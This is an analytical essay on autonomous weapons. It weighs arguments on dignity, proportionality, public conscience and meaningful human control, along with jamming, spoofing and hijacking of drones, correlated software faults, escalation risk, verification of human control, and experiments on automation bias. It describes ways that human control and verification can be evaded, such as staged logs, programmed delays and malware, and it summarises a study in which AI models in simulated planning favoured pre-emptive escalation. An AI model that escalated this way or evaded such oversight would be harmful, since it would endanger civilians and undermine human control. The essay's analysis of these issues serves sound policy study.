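Critics reply that armies already kill impersonally. A gunner who shells a map square does not consider the people in it one by one. Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) argued that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones because they fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect. A response in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), contends that this difference is illusory. A defender of the dignity argument could answer that the gunner at least chose the place and the moment, or could condemn some of the older weapons too, as Sparrow did in 2007 when objecting to anti-personnel mines on similar grounds.

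It is also unclear how far the argument extends beyond weapons that target people. Heyns limits his discussion to force against people. The drone in the example mission looks for a vehicle, but it will probably kill the crew without anyone having considered them individually.

Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, urge campaigners, for tactical reasons, to make dignity their main argument. If campaigners oppose the weapons because software cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, the weapons become acceptable once it can. An argument from dignity would still hold if the technology improved, but it offers little to people who don't already share its moral premise.

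### Proportionality and human judgement

Asaro thinks the proportionality rule, like distinction and military necessity, already implicitly requires human judgement. Human Rights Watch told the UN expert group in May 2025 that the person using the weapon must assess proportionality at the time of the specific attack rather than long before.

There are two arguments for this conclusion. The first is the factual claim that software cannot weigh civilian lives against military advantage. The second is the moral and legal claim that people ought to do the weighing even if software could do it equally well, because it is a moral judgement and the law applies to people.

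The evidence for the factual claim is getting old. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, reviewed 45 studies published between 2013 and 2023 and reported that no practical method existed for imitating the qualitative side of a proportionality assessment. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the absence of a method in 2023 does not show that one is impossible. The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser made the stronger claim that nobody can codify moral reasoning, which *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* disputes. Even if they are right, modern systems learn from examples rather than rules, so they might still match human judgements that nobody can write down. Purves and his colleagues also object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, however well it performs.

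In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, defends human judgement despite his own mistake in combat. He recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio traffic all pointed to an enemy approach. He authorised his men to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He still thinks a person must decide in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. His story could equally support the case against relying on human judgement, since a trained officer with excellent information made the mistake. Ramos accepts that software that flags contradictions might have helped him, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean.

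The best legal reply is that a commander can weigh proportionality before launch. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued along these lines in 2013. An officer could decide that destroying a launcher justifies few or no civilian deaths, then limit where, when and what the weapon can attack so that it stays within that judgement. The weapon would not need to assess proportionality itself. This argument is convincing for a launcher in an empty desert but less so for one near a town, because it assumes that the limits will cover whatever happens after launch.

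Human Rights Watch also points to the history of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. Supporters used to say that armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but states that acquired them repeatedly used them in cities and towns. This history is a reason to doubt promises about where an army will use autonomous weapons, though it doesn't prove that they will spread in the same way.

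### Public conscience and opinion surveys

Campaigners also appeal to the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under its modern form, in Additional Protocol I, people in cases not covered by treaties remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners argue that most people find autonomous weapons abhorrent, so public conscience condemns them and states should prohibit them.

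Surveys show opposition to autonomous weapons. In a 2018 poll by the polling company Ipsos in 26 countries, about 61 per cent of respondents opposed the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and 22 per cent supported it. The campaign against these weapons commissioned the poll, and the question did not mention possible benefits such as fewer casualties.

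Survey results also depend on how analysts report the answers. In a 2013 survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 per cent of all respondents opposed the trend towards fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch cited the same survey as showing 68 per cent opposition, which is also correct but leaves out people without a view.

In 2016, Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, tested whether context changes people's answers by giving different descriptions to different groups of Americans. Support for developing the weapons rose among people who read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Willingness to use the weapons rose when they would protect American troops. For many respondents, opposition seems to depend on the circumstances rather than on a fixed moral conviction.

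Polls can easily test the factual premise that the public opposes autonomous weapons, though the results depend on what the question mentions. The legal premise, that this opposition makes the weapons illegal under the Martens Clause, is harder to defend. Schmitt has argued that the clause applies only where treaties leave a gap, and that detailed rules on attacks already cover these weapons. No treaty defines how large or lasting a majority must be to count as public conscience. Public opposition is a good reason for a government to negotiate a ban, but it is weak evidence that the weapons are already illegal.

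### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons might protect civilians better than soldiers do, because machines don't get frightened, exhausted or angry. A frightened or exhausted soldier may shoot too early, and an angry one may want revenge. Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, makes a similar case in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, and adds that better sensors and more accurate weapons would allow smaller explosive charges, or none.

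One argument for autonomous weapons combines a moral premise, that armies should use whichever method causes the least unlawful harm, with a factual premise, that machines will cause less of it than people. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan. It found that mistaken identification of targets caused about half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible, and that human operators made most of those mistakes. The analysis does not show how many mistakes a machine would have made in the same places.

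Deptula also claims that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate, because by definition they can select targets. That doesn't follow, because a weapon could select a civilian bus as its target.

Heyns thinks it is fairer to compare machines with people in the same situation than with perfect compliance, since machines will sometimes fail. He suggests that experts could look at the results of human and machine targeting and see whether they can tell which is which. If machines consistently did as well or better, he would accept that they can target properly, though he would still object on grounds of dignity.

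However, an average could hide the difference between isolated and widespread failures. One soldier's panic affects one street, but every copy of a weapon may share the same software fault. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warn that a failure could lead an autonomous weapon to attack many wrong targets. A machine also feels no mercy, and it will not refuse an unlawful order unless someone has built it to do so.

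The best reply to Arkin is probably that he compares a machine alone with a soldier alone. Software could instead warn a soldier about a likely mistake and leave the decision to the soldier, as Ramos suggests. If that combination made fewer errors than either alone, Arkin's concern for civilians would be an argument for human control. Whether it does so depends on whether soldiers question the software's output.

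### Is existing law enough?

Some lawyers see no need for a separate rule requiring human control of autonomous weapons. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, like Schmitt and Thurnher, argue that the law of war already governs these weapons because it binds the people who use them. A commander who sends a drone into a crowded town, knowing that it can't distinguish soldiers from civilians there, already breaks the law. On this view, such a rule would either repeat existing duties or forbid attacks that are otherwise lawful.

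Work's CNAS paper develops this into principles for commanders. Only people can make legal determinations or be accountable for them. Anyone who authorises an attack needs enough information about the weapon's expected performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. Once that person has deliberately started a lawful attack, the weapon may complete it without further supervision.

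Few people dispute that existing law applies, but it is doubtful that it will be enough to hold someone accountable. Asaro points out that criminal responsibility usually requires a guilty mind, and that a commander who could not foresee what a weapon would do may lack one. A new rule could make the commander liable for everything the weapon does. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, object that punishing people who lacked real control would be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Only prosecutions could show how often the existing rules would fail.

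In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook finds that autonomous weapons do not inherently violate the law of war, but that they differ fundamentally from earlier weapons and justify an additional standard of meaningful human control. But he calls that standard "useless, and potentially harmful" unless someone specifies what it means in practice.

### One standard for every weapon

Human control is difficult to specify because people control different weapons in different ways. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that Asaro and Sparrow helped to found, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to stop the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone after slinging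 it.

Horowitz and Scharre also give modern examples in which they think people exercise meaningful control. A soldier entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. By 2015, at least 30 countries had human-supervised defences that could fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each shot.

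The CNAS paper adds the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each one finds its own target within seconds. Having a human approve each of these attacks would take 40 operators. Work fears that a blanket rule requiring such approval would push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons. This is a factual prediction, and it could be wrong if armies bought better-supervised precision weapons instead.

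These examples are a strong argument against a fixed checklist, but a requirement can vary with the situation. Human Rights Watch itself accepts that absolute human control is unnecessary. It resists the idea that a quiet setting justifies weaker control, and argues that the available control should determine which settings are acceptable. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, also look for a standard that is neither too strict nor too permissive. They derive people's obligations from the arguments about law, responsibility and dignity. However, an army can more easily claim to have met a flexible standard.

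### What makes control meaningful

Horowitz and Scharre start from a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on. Each press fires a weapon. The person has acted, but knows nothing about the target or the consequences, so the control is not meaningful. Their account requires three things:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
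- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have had proper training.

Meaningful human control does not require any one person to know everything. A pilot may rely on the staff who chose the target, as long as each person is accountable for their own part. The weapon does not need an abort function either. Horowitz and Scharre deliberately leave open whether meaningful control is a new legal duty or just a way of ensuring that people can follow existing law.

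Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin with philosophical work on when people are responsible for their own actions. They propose two necessary conditions for human control, which they call tracking and tracing, and apply them to the whole system of people, procedures and machines.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a commander wants to spare civilians, the attack must change when civilians appear. A system that gets the right answer by luck isn't tracking those reasons. For example, image software that learned to separate wolves from huskies seemed to work well, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A target-recognition system with the same flaw might perform well in trials and then attack the wrong vehicles in a new landscape.

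Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This responsibility can go back to an earlier decision. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive carefully at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

The same person has to understand the weapon and feel responsible for its use. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Everyone may be acting in good faith, yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that nobody has meaningful control. Training might fix this, but a signature on a form would not.

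Their account does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons and the commander is clearly to blame. The account also does not specify which human reasons are relevant, which is a moral and legal question. Once that is settled, engineers can test whether a system responds to those reasons, for example by changing one feature of a scene at a time. Examiners can also test whether commanders understand the weapon.

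### Two ways of approving the launcher mission

The army in the example mission could use its drone in two ways. In the first, an operator watches the video and must approve each strike. In the second, a commander approves the target type, area and time limit before launch, and the drone then flies without a radio link. The first three rows of the table apply Horowitz and Scharre's conditions, and the last two apply tracking and tracing.

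| Condition | Approval of each strike | Approval in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Informed, conscious decision | Met if the operator has time to examine the target; not met if she confirms every prompt | Can be met at launch, if the commander understands what she is authorising |
| Enough information to judge lawfulness | Depends on whether the video shows the target and any civilians nearby | Depends on how well earlier intelligence predicts the scene during the flight |
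| Tested weapon and trained people | Tests must include the display and the radio link | Tests must show how the drone behaves with nobody watching |
| Tracking | The operator must be able to see reasons to refuse, and a refusal must stop the strike | The drone must hold back when the facts change, or the limits must make such changes unlikely |
| Tracing | The operator, or someone else involved, must understand the software's errors and accept responsibility | The commander, or someone else involved, must do the same for strikes that nobody will approve individually |

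If a bus pulls up beside a targeted launcher, an operator with a clear picture and enough time can refuse the strike. If her screen shows only an outline and a score, her approval adds little, and the system may fail to track the commander's wish to spare civilians. A drone without a link to an operator will attack unless its software recognises the bus as a reason not to. But if the commander has confined the drone to a closed military area for ten minutes, a bus is very unlikely to appear. Approval in advance could then give people more control than hurried approval of each strike.

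Approval in advance would be much harder to defend in a busy province over two weeks, because the commander could not know what would be next to each launcher. Asaro would object in any case, because no person would have judged each use of lethal force. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions, by contrast, do not require a separate decision for each target.

An enemy can also defeat human control even when everyone has done their job. An operator who approves a strike based on a spoofed position decides consciously, but on false information, and the system no longer tracks the facts that matter to her. A drone without a communications link can make the same error with nobody watching. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists questions a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether the enemy could tamper with it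 or take it over.

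## Military arguments: speed, jamming, escalation and verification

A force whose weapons can strike without a person's approval might attack more targets, react sooner and keep fighting when the enemy jams its radios. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* attributes most of the weapons' military value to mass and speed, since an army that doesn't need an operator for each drone can field many more. The main military objections are that the weapons might fail in ways nobody can stop and might start or widen a war by mistake.

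### How many people approval takes

If software proposes targets at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the number of people an army needs to review them:

operators = targets per hour × review seconds ÷ 3,600

Reviewing 600 candidate targets an hour at 20 seconds each takes about 3.3 hours of work every hour, so the army needs four operators. At five minutes per target, it needs fifty. Both figures are minimums, because they assume that nobody rests and that proposals arrive evenly. If a hundred arrive at once, fifty operators need ten minutes to review them.

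Some real plans are on this scale. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps adopted Project Maven's software. The ultimate goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to a passage quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the corps has used 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. If those 20 people divided up 1,000 proposals an hour and did nothing but review them, each proposal would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

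Actual strikes have been much less frequent. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, the journalist Katrina Manson told Tech Policy Press. That is about 42 an hour, so four people on duty could spend five minutes reviewing each target. Even if they rejected nine proposed targets for every one they approved, 35 people would be enough. The cost of reviewers is therefore a weak argument against careful approval at this rate, though someone also has to gather the information reviewers need to judge a target in five minutes.

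The formula also shows that a promise of human approval means little without a minimum review time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds. An army could keep that promise whether each review took five minutes or two seconds. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

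Extra operators allow more reviews but do not make any single review faster, so even fifty people cannot give a five-minute review to a missile that will arrive in ten seconds. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues that against an equally capable enemy, a few seconds of radio delay and some minutes of thought can mean losing the target, or losing the weapon before it fires. He thinks the delay does not matter against a much weaker enemy.

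Speed is the best argument for autonomy in missile defence, although some defences work with a person in the loop. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over bases. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and blocks fire near them, and an operator confirms that the target is a rocket or shell before the gun fires. The speed argument is much weaker for weapons that target people, because attackers on foot cover little ground while someone decides. The rocket launchers in the example mission fall in between, since their crews can fire and drive away within minutes.

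### The radio link

If a person must approve each strike, the weapon needs a communications link to that person. An enemy can jam the link, use its signals to locate the drone or the operator, or try to hijack the drone through it. These risks are reasons to build drones that can finish a mission alone, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have moved toward such drones.

But the communications link also lets people correct mistakes. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E was steering a bomb by video towards where they thought a Serbian radar was. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple, and with three seconds left the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. Scharre uses the case to show what a person can add during an attack. Without the link, the bomb would have hit the church unless its own software had recognised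 it.

Being able to recall a weapon matters more the longer it flies. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. HARM, a missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its owner may be unable to call it back. If a fault made both weapons mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have far more time and a larger area in which to find a friendly radar. A reusable drone carrying several missiles could keep attacking until it had fired them all.

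Some designers might deliberately cut the communications link to keep hackers out, which Scharre considers a poor trade-off. Cutting it makes a break-in less likely, but malware can still get in during maintenance, for instance on a USB stick, and the owner would then have no way to regain control. This argument is convincing for a large drone on a long patrol, but less so for a small one that explodes within ten minutes, because the owner would have little time to retake it anyway.

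Armies also have options between a perfect link and none. Jam-resistant radios work over shorter distances and carry less data, but a drone could use one to send a single picture of the target and its surroundings to a person in a nearby vehicle. This puts the person closer to the fighting, and a still picture may not show that a bus is approaching.

Scharre distinguishes three rules for a weapon that loses contact. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited lethal force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets it finds. An enemy can protect its launchers from a fail-safe weapon by jamming the link, but jamming does not stop a fail-deadly weapon from attacking them.

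A drone that works without a link to an operator is also more valuable to a captor, because it must carry everything it needs to find and attack a target. A drone carries little targeting software if an operator identifies every target from a video feed. The National Interest argues that targeting software may be useless to a captor if it depends on one aircraft's engines, sensors and weapons, but that a thief could carry a separable module away on a hard drive. Armies can also add locks that limit what a captor can do.

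### Three control arrangements under attack

An army can require remote approval of each strike, let the weapon attack under supervision, or approve attacks in advance within set limits. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a form of the third option for missions without a communications link. The commander sets the area, period and classes of target, software checks each act against those limits, and a separate hardware mechanism can stop the machine.

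The table assumes that the first two arrangements use a radio link and that the third uses none after launch.

| Enemy action | Remote approval of each strike | Supervised autonomy | Bounded advance approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A fail-safe drone cannot attack new targets | The supervisor can no longer stop an attack; the drone's programming decides whether it continues | There is no command link to jam, but jammed satellite navigation can leave the drone unsure whether it is inside its area |
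| Spoofing | The operator may notice that the picture and the map disagree, unless both are false | The supervisor has the same chance, but must act before the drone does | Nobody can notice during the flight, and a false position moves the permitted area |
| Hijacking | An intruder may forge approvals; the owner may notice and retake the drone | An intruder may redirect the drone or block the order to stop, and it can attack several targets before the owner reacts | An intruder has no radio route after launch; if malware got in earlier, the owner cannot intervene |
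| Capture | The drone may hold little targeting software, but it holds radio equipment and perhaps secret keys | The drone holds targeting software as well as radio equipment and keys | The drone holds targeting software and its mission limits, which a captor may try to change |

Advance approval does best against jamming and in-flight hijacking. Remote approval does best against spoofing, if the operator has time and some information the enemy has not falsified. Supervised autonomy does worst overall when it depends on radio, because it gives an enemy both a link to attack and targeting software to capture. Supervised autonomy is much safer on a ship or base, where the controls run through wires and the crew can walk over and switch the gun off.

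Some limits on an advance approval are also harder to defeat with false signals than others. Even if an enemy fakes a drone's satellite position, a timer on the drone's own clock will still end the mission on schedule.

### One flaw in every copy

Scharre worries most about a software fault that every copy of a weapon shares and that an enemy could find and trigger on purpose. He argues that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

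If an army launches 1,000 drones and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target, it should expect ten wrong attacks on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of more than thirty is less than one in a million. If a single shared flaw causes all the errors, all 1,000 drones will attack the wrong target one time in a hundred, and none will the rest of the time. Tests that measured only the average would show no difference in safety between the two cases.

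Rare errors also add up. Scharre points out that a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking its own side could cause hundreds of such attacks in a large campaign with millions of encounters between weapons and friendly forces, even though an official might consider it quite safe.

Human crews make correlated errors too, because they share training, orders and intelligence. All the evidence that Ramos had in Afghanistan pointed to the same wrong place. If fifty operators approve proposals from the same software and see only what it shows them, their approvals may all repeat its mistake. A person helps against a shared flaw only if they have independent evidence or the authority to stop the whole fleet after the first bad strike. The authority is easier to provide, and Scharre stresses it. He thinks people can keep one failure from becoming many, though he accepts that they will not prevent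 every failure.

### Accidental escalation

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. The first official report blamed an automated sale that ran in 20 minutes instead of several hours and set off rapid trading by other firms' algorithms. Researchers and officials have since disputed that account, but most analyses find that automated trading at least made the crash worse. Scharre compares automated trading with rival autonomous weapons, whose owners, like trading firms, would not share their software with each other. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt a war.

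Suppose two navies send armed autonomous boats to patrol the same strait during a crisis. One boat mistakes a flare for an attack and fires, and the other side's boats fire back. By the time an officer looks at a screen, both countries have lost boats and each can see that the other attacked. Scharre warns that a government that sends such weapons on patrol may be handing them the decision to start fighting as well as the choice of target.

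Speed could also make escalation harder to stop. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that shorter decision times increase errors of judgement and weaken hotlines, the direct lines that leaders use to calm a crisis. Leaders who do talk might also struggle to reassure each other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that a state whose AI weapon causes an unintended disaster may be unable to explain it or promise that it will not happen again.

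The best reply is that people escalate too. Scharre praises Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, but he also notes an alarming number of near-nuclear incidents over 60 years, when people were in charge. A frightened crew may fire first to save their own lives, whereas an uncrewed boat can let the enemy fire first because nobody is aboard to panic or die. Whether autonomy makes a crisis more dangerous therefore depends heavily on the weapon's rules. An uncrewed boat is probably safer than a nervous crew if it never fires without approval, but probably not if it may attack anything it classifies as hostile.

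There is little direct evidence either way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which AI models in simulated military planning tended to recommend pre-emptive strikes and rapid escalation, often without a clear strategic reason. Those models gave strategic advice and are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about a boat's targeting software. *AI and Autonomy in War*, published in 2018 by the defence research organisation CNA, judged the real risk from the commonly voiced fears to be low, because armed forces use weapons within a larger process that has other checks. This reasoning holds only where those checks still have time to work.

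### Whether restraint loses wars

Many governments fear that they will limit themselves and then face an enemy that has not. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", and that the United States and China both declined to sign a declaration on military AI in 2026. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two rivals does better by arming whatever the other does, but if both arm, both are worse off than if neither had.

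In *Beyond Belief*, a US Army War College essay, Hill and Gerras (2024) conclude that moral objections should not limit the development of military AI that makes lethal decisions independently. They say such objections have a "dismal record" of limiting horrible weapons, and that rules work better after a technology has spread, especially when both sides have it. The record is more mixed, since states banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had widely adopted them. If rules do work better once both sides have the weapons, that favors negotiating fairly soon, because autonomous drones have already killed soldiers in eastern Ukraine, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) notes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*.

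The prisoner's dilemma also applies only if an army always gains by removing the person. An army often does gain in missile defence, but a weapon that misses its target or attacks its own side harms its owner. The National Interest notes that the United States gave up chemical weapons partly because they were unreliable. The Assad government in Syria still used them extensively. Scharre doubted in 2016 that armies needed fully autonomous weapons for attack, though jamming in Ukraine has since strengthened the case for drones that can finish an attack alone. Requiring human approval for strikes on people would probably disadvantage an army much less than requiring it for shooting down incoming missiles, so states could accept the first rule without the second.

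A rival still has to believe the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem for the United States and much more powerful AI, but two of its points apply here. An aggressive government can pretend to be restrained until it would benefit from breaking its word, and a sincere one may be replaced. The Pentagon could sincerely require human approval today and rewrite its directive after an election. States can make a promise more damaging to break, for example by giving it publicly, but a rival would have more reason to trust a promise that it could check.

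### Checking that a person is in control

The same drone can often attack under remote control or by itself, and the difference may be a software setting. Inspectors could in principle read the software, but Altmann expects armed forces to refuse them access, and points out that a crew could load another version as soon as the inspectors left. He considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack autonomously. Most proposals therefore look for evidence during or after an attack.

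Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests watching for reactions too fast for a person and for swarms too large for any plausible number of operators. Someone hiding autonomy could program a delay of several seconds, but this would give up some of the speed that made autonomy attractive. Checking reaction times would therefore still have some value against fast weapons, though it would be nearly useless against a drone that searches for an hour before it attacks. Swarm size can also mislead inspectors, because hundreds of drones may be following routes that people programmed beforehand.

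Investigators can also examine wrecks. A drone that has no means of receiving remote commands was probably autonomous, but a cheat could fit a receiver and never use it. Kallenborn regards the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. That seems too strong, since simple autonomous weapons do not need AI. Encryption and self-destruct mechanisms also hinder inspection, and armies have good reasons to install both, since they help keep a drone's secrets from an enemy.

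Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud propose secure logs. For each attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon separately records when it fired. A computer turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the record is altered and that can't be used to reconstruct the record. An international organisation collects the hashes soon afterwards. Months later, when the records would no longer help an enemy, it asks for some of the originals and checks that they produce the same hashes. The station also sends its hash to the weapon at the time of the attack, as evidence that a link existed between them.

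A matching hash shows that nobody changed the record after making it, but a state could stage the video, feed false data into the recorder, or leave some drones out of the scheme. Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating systematically. Inspectors could use the logs to detect hurried approval by counting the seconds between the picture appearing and the operator's command. This method would not suit a drone that flies without a link under advance approval. Such a drone's records could prove what limits a commander had set, but the drone could not meet Altmann's proposed rule that a person must control every attack.

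The most ambitious proposal would build verification into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a security processor that sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could confirm facts about what the chip has done without revealing everything else, and enforce rules on what the chip does next. They developed the idea mainly for data centres, but suggest that states might use it to prove that their drones require a human in the loop, a use they call "still quite speculative".

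If the processor only reports, its owner can stop reporting at any time. Aarne and Petrie think the arrangement could still hold if both sides want it and each can respond when the other stops. If the processor enforces a rule, the owner might replace it with an unrestricted chip when war begins, and Aarne and Petrie leave open how to prevent that. The rule would also be hard to write, because a chip can check that an approval message carries a valid signature but not whether a person studied the target or a script approved every request.

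A state might also cheat by compromising devices in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. This would give about a 63 per cent chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but less than a 10 per cent chance for a batch of 100. For rivals who distrust each other's factories, Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each device with one processor from each side and locking it if their outputs differ. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that commercial chips can already report on the software they run, but that flexible guarantees, hardware off-switches and reports reliable enough for governance still need research.

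Such hardware could also create a new way to attack the weapon. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc that designed the processor might hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to restrict the other side's chips. A state that accepted a rival's processor in its drones would have to be sure that the rival could not switch the drones off.

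## Experiments on people who approve machine-recommended targets

A secure log can prove that an operator approved a strike, but not that she would have refused a bad one. Researchers can test whether people refuse bad recommendations by giving them a mix of right and wrong ones and counting how many of each they accept.

People can err by accepting wrong recommendations (automation bias) or rejecting right ones (algorithm aversion). Critics of military AI mostly worry about automation bias, because it would make human approval a formality. The legal scholar Shereshevsky objects in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that writers on law and ethics often assume this bias without evidence. Several experiments have tested for it, with conflicting results.

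### What a reviewer catches and what she loses

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. (All the numbers here are invented.) A reviewer rejects 60 per cent of the wrong targets and 10 per cent of the right ones. She stops 60 bad strikes, lets 40 through and turns down 90 valid targets. The army attacks the remaining 850 targets, of which 4.7 per cent are wrong, compared with 10 per cent without a review.

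Her review prevented 60 wrongful attacks, but she decided correctly only 870 times, while someone who approved everything would have been correct 900 times. An officer who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that the review was a waste of time. Of her 150 refusals, 90 were mistakes. If colleagues check the refusals afterwards, they will usually find that the software was right, and she may learn to stop refusing.

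If she gets tired, she might approve more readily, rejecting only 30 per cent of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the right ones. Or she might lose the ability to tell wrong targets from right ones and reject 30 per cent of both.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets attacked | Valid targets lost | Share of attacks that are wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the army attacks everything | 100 | 0 | 10% | 900 |
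| Alert | 40 | 90 | 4.7% | 870 |
| Tired, approves more | 70 | 45 | 7.6% | 885 |
| Tired, cannot tell them apart | 70 | 270 | 10% | 660 |

A commander would soon notice a reviewer who rejected 270 valid targets. The reviewer who approves more targets is harder to spot because she agrees with the software more often and her overall accuracy rises, even though wrong attacks increase from 40 to 70.

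A second reviewer might help. If he is as good as the alert reviewer and checks everything she approves, only 16 wrong targets get through, though the number of valid targets rejected rises to 171. This assumes that his mistakes are independent of hers, which is doubtful if he sees only what she saw.

The number of targets matters as well as the error rates. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. If one recommendation in ten is wrong in both cases, the alert reviewer approves 4 wrong targets a year from the human-led process and about 730 from the AI system.

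Filling in such a table for real reviewers requires measuring how often they reject wrong targets and how often they reject right ones. Few experiments have measured both well.

### Evidence that people trust machines too much

In a 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, people on a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of photographs marked as friend or enemy. They then had to decide from memory whether one of the targets was an enemy and whether to kill it. A robot gave them advice that was actually random. When the advice contradicted their decision, people changed their minds more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to about 50.

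The participants had nothing to check the robot against because the marked photograph was no longer visible. The experiment is good evidence that people will defer to a machine that sounds confident when they are unsure, even when deciding whether to kill. It is weaker evidence about what an officer would do with live video and several minutes to watch it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. After answering, they received advice and could change their answer. They were told that the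 advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this source was either well tested or still in testing. Whether the advice was right or wrong was random.

They did so 23 per cent of the time. They followed a well-tested human slightly more often than a well-tested AI, but preferred a half-tested AI to a half-trained human. Their reliance on AI also depended on how much they already knew about it. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

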